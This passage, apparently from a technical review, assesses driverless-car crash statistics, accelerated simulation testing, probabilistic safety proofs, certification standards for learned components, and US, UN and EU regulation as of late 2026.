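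The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, has made an independent comparison. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.32 (95% interval 0.25–0.40).

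Ratios for single crash types are much less certain:

| Crash type | Waymo crashes | Ratio to human rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Hit another vehicle from behind | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |

Although the analysts were independent, the mileage came from Waymo and the crash descriptions from the operators. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) gives a reason for caution about such descriptions. A language model that read them identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that it was. Jang therefore used the points of contact to study rear-end crashes, and found that other vehicles struck driverless cars about eight times as often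 as driverless cars struck them. This supports the low figure for hitting others from behind. Outsiders can't calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo, because US rules don't require those companies to report their mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

These data show that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury and airbag crashes than the average driver on surface streets in these cities. The evidence on serious injuries is also strong, despite the small count. It is not yet clear whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes. In the human data that Teoh and colleagues used, vehicles were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash.) At that rate, a fleet would be involved in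 about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, and Waymo's cars would have to have been in no more than one for the difference to be statistically significant. Waymo says it has too few miles to draw a conclusion about deaths and gives no separate figure for them.

The comparison leaves out freeways, where California has barred the cars because of how they drove in construction zones. It also leaves out dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash, such as the illegal school-bus passes that continued after Waymo's fix.

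### Is the average driver the right benchmark?

Koopman objects that the figures for human drivers include people who are drunk or looking at a phone, as well as old cars without modern safety features. *Better Than Whom?*, a newsletter article from Changing Lanes, makes the same point about impaired and distracted drivers. The objection matters for certification because the new United Nations regulation requires driving at least as well as a competent human, which is a higher standard than matching the average driver.

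Waymo replies that its comparison measures the effect of replacing the driving that people actually do. It also says that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. There is better evidence on the effect of including old cars in the comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92% less frequent than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% less frequent than for the newest ones. These figures imply that injury claims were only about a fifth less frequent for the newest human-driven vehicles than for all of them, a difference far too small to explain Waymo's result.

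To compare its software with attentive drivers, Waymo uses a computer model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the road. It has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Both comparisons depend on accurate simulations.

If we roughly assume that careful drivers in new cars crash half as often as the average driver, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 64% instead of 82%, and the IIHS ratio would be 0.64, with an interval that still ends below 1. The advantage would be smaller but would remain unless careful drivers are considerably safer than that.

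Driverless cars often travel with nobody inside who could be hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Jang found that 28% of driverless cars' crashes caused an injury, compared with 44% when the driverless car had people inside and 66% for human-driven vehicles. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven vehicles. This weakens claims about how mild the crashes are, but it has less effect on claims about how often they happen. Waymo notes that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that deploy airbags have fallen as much as injury crashes.

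**Unreported crashes and local risk.** The choice of human data can change the benchmark severalfold. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report, which multiplies the police figure by 1/(1 − 0.32) = 1.47. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo gives more weight to dense districts, while the IIHS averaged a whole urban area. Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers by Waymo's figures and 76% fewer by the IIHS's, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its size.

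### After an update or in a new city

A failure rate applies only to the software version and conditions for which it was measured. Waymo's school-bus fault appeared only after a software update, so no amount of driving before the update could have revealed it.

Miles driven with an old software version count as evidence for a new version only under an added assumption. If the update cannot have raised the failure rate by more than a factor k, then n failure-free miles with the old version give an upper bound of 3k/n on the new version's failure rate. It is hard to justify a value for k. Replaying recorded drives can show that the new software still handles them, but the update may also change what the car does in situations that were not recorded.

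For a move to another city, write the failure rate as an average over types of situation s:

r = Σ m(s) r(s)

Here m(s) is the share of miles in situation s, and r(s) is the failure rate there. If each r(s) stays the same and no situation is more than k times as common in the new city, the overall rate rises by at most a factor of k. Suppose snow accounts for 0.1% of a fleet's past miles and 10% of miles in the new city, and everything else is about equally common. Then k is 100, and 300 million failure-free miles support an upper bound of 1 failure per million miles in the new city, instead of 1 per 100 million. Waymo says its current cities have no appreciable snowfall, so k has no finite value for a snowy city. Each r(s) can also change, for example if the new city's traffic signals look different.

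Restarting the count with each software version gives quick answers only about common crashes. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every six weeks, so each version drives 24 million miles. At the human rates above, that distance would include an average of about 90 injury crashes, 5 crashes with a serious injury or death, and 0.5 fatal crashes. Six weeks is ample time to compare injury crash rates, but even a version with no fatal crashes would provide almost no evidence about its fatal crash rate.

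Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because dividing them by version would make the results less certain. It uses separate tests to argue that a new version is safe to release. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to new locations or other companies. Their figure for Austin, a crash rate 3% above that of human drivers, came from only two crashes. Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark over 21 million miles in Austin.

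### Accelerated testing

A simulator can put a new version of the driving software through dangerous situations before it goes on the road. But most simulated trips are as uneventful as real ones, so waiting for failures to occur naturally takes an enormous amount of computing. Accelerated testing uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then weights the results to reflect how often those events occur in real traffic.

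Let x be a whole scenario, such as a trip, and let f(x) be 1 if the car crashes in it and 0 otherwise. P(x) is the probability of the scenario in real traffic, and Q(x) is its probability in the test. The true failure rate is

Σ P(x) f(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x)/Q(x)] · f(x).

Engineers can therefore draw n scenarios from Q and estimate the rate as

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

For example, suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car on 1 trip in 10,000, and the car hits 1 in 100 of these pedestrians. The true rate is then 1 crash per million trips, and observing 96 crashes, enough for 20% precision, would take 96 million ordinary trips. If a pedestrian steps out on half of the simulated trips instead, the car crashes on 1 trip in 200, so 96 crashes take only 19,200 trips, 5,000 times fewer. Each simulated crash counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash, so the estimate is (96/19,200) × 0.0002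 = 10⁻⁶ crashes per trip, which is the true rate.

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2017), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane-Change Scenarios Based on Importance Sampling Techniques*, made simulated drivers cut in front of an automated car more dangerously than real drivers do, and reported that this sped up testing by a factor of about 2,000 to 20,000. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, trained the surrounding vehicles to choose when to make dangerous manoeuvres. They also tested a real car on a track among simulated traffic, and reported speed-ups by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000.

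The method speeds up the search only for dangers that the designers thought to make more common in the test. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a mattress falls off a lorry ahead, which happens on 1 trip in a million. The true rate is then 2 crashes per million trips. If the designers didn't make these events more common, a test of 19,200 trips has less than a 2% chance of including a falling mattress. The test will almost always give half the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval.

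### What an inaccurate simulator does to the answer

A simulator replaces P(x), the probability of situation x, with an estimate P̂(x), and f(x), whether the car crashes in that situation, with a prediction f̂(x). Errors in the two multiply. If pedestrians step out on 1 trip in 2,000 but on only 1 in 10,000 in the simulator, the estimated crash rate is five times too low. If the simulated camera images are also too clean, so that the simulated car hits 1 in 500 of those pedestrians instead of 1 in 100, the estimate is 25 times too low. Running more simulated trips would not correct either error.

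Simulation can also overestimate how often a system fails. For example, a test based on the fog formula that Ghalan and colleagues abandoned could have produced too many failures, because their network overreacted to it. Engineers can measure such differences for common events by comparing simulated drives with real ones, but they have hardly any real cases of the rarest crashes to compare with. The gap between simulation and reality does the most harm for these crashes, because accelerated testing draws most of its scenarios from them.

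### Proving that the risk is below a threshold

He and colleagues, who would rather prove a low failure rate than perfect safety, state the two goals formally for a system S in an environment Env. The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it holds for them:

- **Provable deterministic safety:** S, Env ⊨ x is safe, for every scenario x.
- **Provable probabilistic safety:** S, Env ⊨ E[f(x)] < θ.

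E[f(x)], the average of f over the true distribution of scenarios, is the failure rate, and θ is the highest rate that society will accept. A machine may fail in some scenarios as long as they are rare enough. Developers would reduce the provable risk step by step, lowering θ as they go.

The example thresholds He and colleagues give would take very different amounts of testing to verify by counting failures alone. A robot that handles objects is allowed to fail on at most 10⁻⁴ of items. By the rule of three, 30,000 items without a failure would show this with 95% confidence, which takes three and a half days at one item every 10 seconds. For aircraft, the threshold is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Verifying it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for over 340 years. For driverless cars, they cite a crash rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ "per population", which half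 the respondents in a survey would accept. This rate is hard to use as stated because it doesn't specify a distance or a length of time.

A limit on the average failure rate also permits a machine to fail every time in one rare situation. If 1 item in 20,000 is a certain kind of glass jar and the robot always drops it, the robot can still meet the limit of 10⁻⁴. Regulators could set separate thresholds for situations they consider especially serious, such as driving near schools.

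The more fundamental objection is that the proof needs the true distribution of scenarios, which nobody has. Let δ be the largest amount by which the model can be wrong about the probability of any set of scenarios. Even if the simulator predicts every crash correctly, the guarantee is only

true failure rate ≤ calculated failure rate + δ.

A proof that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ therefore needs a δ smaller than 10⁻⁴. If the model omits a type of scenario that occurs 2 times in 10,000, and the machine always fails in it, the conclusion is false even if the rest of the proof is rigorous.

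The rule of three applies here too. To show by observation that scenarios missing from the model have a total probability below δ, engineers need about 3/δ real scenarios, all of which the model covers. This is feasible for the robot, but the aircraft threshold again requires billions of hours. Engineers can collect ordinary traffic scenarios from human-driven cars before they release a driverless one, which is an advantage over counting crashes, but those recordings can't show how people will react to the driverless car. Assuming the worst about such reactions, as He and colleagues propose, removes the need for a distribution but brings back some of the excessive caution for which they criticise deterministic proofs.

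## Certification standards for learned components

Written standards largely determine whether an assessor accepts a failure rate, a proof or a safety filter as evidence. A standard describes agreed good practice and binds a manufacturer only if a law or a customer requires it. Older safety standards deal with broken parts and faulty code. Standards bodies began publishing separate documents for learned components only a few years ago.

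### Four standards for one car

ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic parts. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (how common the situation is, up to 4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avert the harm, up to 3). Sums of 7, 8, 9 and 10 correspond to levels A, B, C and D, and D is the strictest. If the stopping car's brakes fail at 20 m/s, someone could die (severity 3), the situation is common (exposure 4), and there is no driver to step in (controllability 3). The sum is 10, which is level D, so random hardware faults should make the brakes fail less than about once in 100 million hours.

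A network can report that a box 40 m away is 60 m away even when no part of the system is broken. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, so it does not directly address any of the three problems, although the car still needs it for the computer and the brakes.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that remain when every part works as designed. In the Uber crash, for example, the software reported no sensor failures. Engineers applying the standard look for triggering conditions, such as low sun, that turn a known limitation into a danger, and for hazardous scenarios nobody has thought of yet. This makes it the main standard for uncertain inputs, and it also covers inaccurate models.

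Engineers cannot list the unknown scenarios, but they can roughly estimate how often new types will appear. The Good-Turing formula estimates this rate as the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the hours of observation. If 20 triggering conditions each occurred only once in 10,000 hours of driving, engineers should expect a new one about every 500 hours. The formula does not estimate how dangerous the new condition will be.

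ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both of these standards to AI in road vehicles. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage its training data as carefully as code, test it against those requirements and monitor it in use. It mostly addresses model inaccuracy. It doesn't set an acceptable error rate for perception networks or provide a method for analyzing them.

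UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case for the whole machine. According to the National Academies, the case must cover design decisions, risk assessments, tests and mitigation, and be updated as the product changes. Koopman, the critic of Waymo, led the drafting. UL 4600 applies to all three problems because the developer must argue that each is under control. But the developer chooses the argument, so two companies can both follow the standard and produce evidence of very different strength.

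### Aircraft and robots

Aviation engineers traditionally follow a V-shaped process that runs down from requirements to code, then up through tests of larger and larger parts. The European regulator EASA has turned this into a W by adding a second V for preparing data, training the network and verifying the trained model. Christensen and colleagues list what EASA asks for in its concept paper on this "learning assurance", including stable behaviour across the whole operational design domain (ODD) and a numerical bound on generalization (performance on new data).

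The simplest bound of this kind comes from a test set. If a network makes errors on a fraction ê of n independent test images, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

ê + √(3/(2n)).

With 10,000 test images, the margin on the network's estimated error rate is 1.2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.01 points takes 150 million images, although the rule of three gives a much tighter bound when the network makes no errors at all. These bounds address the model's average inaccuracy on images like those in the test. EASA accepts that no finite test set can certify correct behaviour on every input, so an applicant needs further evidence.

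For collision avoidance, Christensen and colleagues exhaustively compare the network with the lookup table, which amounts to testing every requirement. This comparison is not possible for a runway camera, which has no such table. Engineers have shown that some learned components, including one that classifies runway signs, are compatible with conventional aviation assurance up to level C on a scale from E to A, where A is for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. Part of the reason may be that level C requires tests to execute every statement of the code, which is easy for a network. The conventional methods are not enough above level C.

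SAE and EUROCAE, the US and European bodies that write many aviation standards, have a joint group working on AS6983, a standard for machine learning. In August 2026, Christensen and colleagues still called it forthcoming.

The main standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, had a major revision in 2025. It deals mostly with what the machine does physically: how it stops, how fast it moves near people and how hard it may touch them. For a brief, blunt blow to the chest, the usual limit is 280 N. Suppose the moving part of an arm acts like a 5 kg mass and hits a 40 kg torso that gives like a spring of stiffness k = 25,000 N/m. The two masses combine to μ = 5 × 40/(5 + 40) = 4.4 kg, and the highest permitted speed is

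v = F/√(μk) = 280/√(4.4 × 25,000) = 0.84 m/s.

If a verified controller keeps an arm within the standard's speed limit, the arm complies regardless of which neural network chooses its movements. The standard avoids the problems of uncertain inputs, inaccurate models and networks that resist analysis by limiting the harm the arm can do. This no longer works when the arm has to move faster and slow down only when someone is near, because safety then depends on detecting people.

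Cutting the power is not a safe way to stop a humanoid that falls over without it. Since 2025, ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. The same year, an IEEE study group on humanoids recommended that standards bodies first agree on how to classify such robots and measure their stability. Until they do, manufacturers have no agreed test to show that a humanoid is stable enough to work beside people.

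### What replaces traceability

The stopping car must report any stationary obstacle taller than 0.5 m within 60 m. In the radar version, a reviewer can trace this requirement to a few lines of code.

Suppose a perception network with 98,000 weights does the job. Nearly every weight takes part in the calculation for nearly every image, so the requirement traces to all 98,000, as does the requirement not to brake for manhole covers. Engineers use the trace to find requirements that nobody implemented and parts that serve no purpose, but it can't reveal either if every requirement leads to every weight. Retraining the network to ignore manhole covers may also change every weight, so engineers have to repeat the tests for obstacles.

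The National Academies' replacement follows the requirement through the data:

1. Engineers divide the ODD into scenarios, such as a grey box on the road under low sun.
2. For each scenario they specify how many training images the network needs and what must vary in them, such as distance, height, colour and light.
3. They record which images they used for each version of the network.
4. A separate team writes its own data requirements, collects its own images and measures the error rate in each scenario.

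Step 2 relies on a learning curve, which shows how error falls as training data grows. Suppose the network misses 4% of obstacles in fog after training on 10,000 foggy images and 2% after 100,000. If each further tenfold increase in images also halves the error, reaching 0.1% would take about 2 billion images. The designers will probably choose a less ambitious target and spend the money on a second sensor.

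A complete trace of this kind proves that somebody collected images of grey boxes under low sun, but the network may not have learned to rely on the box itself. The National Academies therefore call for tests that change the background or other irrelevant details and check whether the output stays the same.

Their other findings describe how far machine learning practice is from safety engineering:

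- Learned components have significant error rates, partly because sensors miss things and partly because the methods are statistical. The rest of the machine must hedge against those errors.
- To make hedging possible, each component must give calibrated estimates of its uncertainty.
- On open roads, new things keep appearing, so developers need a permanent process for detecting them, collecting data and retraining.
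- The training data must vary in every way that will matter in use, and nobody can check this before deployment.
- Current components fall short of safety-critical standards because their training discounts rare events. Developers must redesign them to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain.

The proposed method does not fully meet the requirement in the last finding. Measuring accuracy by scenario improves on a single overall score, because good results in sunshine can no longer offset failures in fog. But the result is still an average within each scenario, so it can hide a certain kind of box that the network always misses.

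### A safety case for the stopping car

Suppose an assessor will accept the stopping car if it hits a stationary obstacle on at most 1 in a million approaches within its ODD. The developer can divide that allowance among the supporting claims. By the union bound, the car meets the limit if the shares add up to no more than 1 in a million.

| Claim | Problem | Evidence | Failures allowed per million approaches |
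| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The car is on dry asphalt, in daylight, at 20 m/s or less | Limits of the ODD | Tests of the road-wetness sensor and the speed limiter | 0.2 |
| The sensor readings contain enough information to place the obstacle to within 5 m | Input uncertainty | Search for triggering conditions under ISO 21448, checks for a dirty lens, a second sensor | 0.2 |
| The brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² after at most 0.5 s | Model inaccuracy (physics) | Brake tests, timing measurements, hardware analysis under ISO 26262 | 0.1 |
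| From such readings, the network never overstates the distance by more than 5 m | Model inaccuracy (perception) and analyzability | Data records and tests by scenario under ISO/PAS 8800 | 0.5 |
| The policy brakes fully at an estimated 48.3 m or less | None | Proof of a short program | 0 |

The brake claim needs few tests. If 200 stops average 7.2 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s², 6 m/s² is six standard deviations below the average. For a normal distribution, the chance of a stop that weak is about 1 in a billion. Real brakes won't follow a normal distribution exactly that far below the average, but engineers understand friction and wear well enough to justify a generous margin.

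The claim about the network is the weakest. Perception errors have no comparable physics, so engineers can't extrapolate from ordinary errors of half a metre to the rare image in which an obstacle disappears. They have to count excessive errors instead. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.5 per million approaches takes 6 million independent approaches without an excessive error.

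An emergency brake with its own sensor reduces how much testing the network needs, but the brake must be tested too. If it catches 999 of every 1,000 obstacles that the network misses, the network may fail on 1 approach in 2,000, and 6,000 approaches are enough to show that. Showing that the brake catches 999 in 1,000 of those obstacles, however, takes about 3,000 cases in which the network failed. At one failure per 2,000 approaches, collecting them takes 6 million approaches again. Engineers could switch the network off and test the brake alone, but that tests it in ordinary conditions and not in the fog or spray where the network tends to fail.

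Adding a second detector therefore saves no testing if all the evidence comes from counting failures in tests. It helps when engineers know something about the brake that they don't know about the network. For example, the geometry of Bansal and colleagues' lidar guard guarantees that it detects obstacles above a certain height while the sensor works. Engineers then have to justify that height and show that the sensor is working, and both are far easier than checking the network.

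A developer can also choose a task with a better fallback. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a safety case for a drone that inspects underground mines, where a collision could at worst cause an explosion. The work focused on the function that makes the drone retrace its path and land if something fails, such as the signal. Assuring this function is a much smaller task than assuring everything the drone does during an inspection, although the drone still has to find its way back without GPS.

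### The law in late 2026

**United Nations rules.** The vote of 24 June 2026 produced two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. It is not in force yet. In a formal notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object, and the regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties do. It will therefore probably take effect at the end of January 2027. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also covers the United States. It takes effect only through national law, and a country that can't incorporate it has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

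UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) explains that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and keep reporting on performance after sale. Session reports in UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) note that the rules rely more on these processes and on the safety case than on pass/fail tests. Assessors still run some confirmatory tests, and the European Commission's *ADS* (2026) explains that they may choose scenarios based on the safety case's claims.

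This is a sensible way to regulate machines that differ so much, but it depends heavily on the assessor. Even the central benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver", is open to interpretation. The UK's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) proposes that each manufacturer explain how it determines that level, and allows for different approaches. The UK has also pointed out that some requirements have no matching assessment instructions, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle regulation. Li and colleagues report that industry engineers also worry that strict obedience to traffic law can be unsafe, for example when a car has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. They want regulators to require an open ranking of priorities instead.

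The rules don't yet deal separately with cars driven by one large network. In October 2026, Japan raised concerns that such a network's decisions are opaque, its behaviour is hard to reproduce and the cause of an accident is hard to find. It proposed working out whether these cars need their own requirements, and for now the analyzability problem is on a work programme.

**United States.** Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and NHTSA doesn't approve a model before sale. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk, the manufacturer has to recall the vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and order a recall. The federal standards include no general test of how well software drives. The main difficulty they have posed for driverless cars is that some procedures assume a driver, for example by calling for a brake pedal. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research*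 (2025) covers a review of 81 standards for problems automated vehicles may have in showing compliance. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until July 2027.

States control access to their roads, and some check driverless cars much more closely than others before allowing them to operate. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and deployment, and it can restrict them, as it did with Waymo's freeway ban. Under a 2025 law, Texas authorizes driverless commercial operators based largely on their own written statements that their vehicles meet a list of conditions.

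In the European Union, robots in factories and warehouses come under the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most products themselves, but six categories need an outside assessor, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) explains. Two of the six concern systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It is unclear whether this includes a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Both categories also cover only safety functions. If a large network moves a robot's arm and a conventional program caps its force, the manufacturer could argue that only the program performs a safety function and that no outside assessor is needed. That would reward a good design, provided the cap covers every way the arm can hurt someone.

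The EU's AI Act was supposed to add its own duties for high-risk systems in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them, citing late technical standards as one reason. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The amendment removes machinery from the AI Act's direct technical duties, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to write equivalent duties into the Machinery Regulation, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains. Cars and aircraft were already outside the direct duties because they have their own approval laws. So in late 2026 no AI Act duty for high-risk systems applies to any of the machines discussed here, although general product safety law does.

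### Approval before use and correction afterwards

The argument for approval before use is that recall begins with a failure, and the people it injures haven't agreed to take part in a test. The same fault can also cause crashes across a whole fleet. Suppose a new fault causes one serious crash per 20 million miles, engineers recognise the pattern after three crashes, and the repair takes six weeks. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week, engineers recognise the fault after 15 weeks, and it has caused about four crashes by the time the repair is ready. With a fleet ten times as large, they recognise it after a week and a half, but the cars drive another 240 million miles before the repair, and the fault causes about 15 crashes in all. By taking the cars off the road until the repair is ready, a regulator can prevent about 12 crashes in the larger fleet, compared with about one in the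 smaller fleet.

The case for correcting problems after release is also strong. The most important evidence takes hundreds of millions of miles to collect, so an assessor can't have it before release. The National Academies also found that some assumptions can't be checked before deployment. If the cars are safer than human drivers, waiting also leads to more injuries. At the injury rates that Waymo publishes, there are about three more injury crashes for every million miles that people drive instead. However, regulators know those rates only because the cars were already driving.

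The UN rules combine the two by requiring a safety case before approval and monitoring afterwards. Monitoring works best if it gives warning before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission study of such warning signs, based on recordings of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an AUROC of 0.883. This measure is useful for rear-end collisions, but it would not have flagged Waymo's school-bus violations, since a car can pass a stopped bus illegally while keeping a good distance from every vehicle.

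Approval before use is hardest to apply to software updates. Operating safely on open roads involves retraining, but each new version is a different network from the one the assessor saw. In October 2026, the Netherlands proposed auditing how a company manages data, training, tests and changes, so that it would not need a new approval for every model update. Companies could then repair faults quickly, but they could also introduce new ones without an outside check, and a routine software release did introduce Waymo's school-bus fault.
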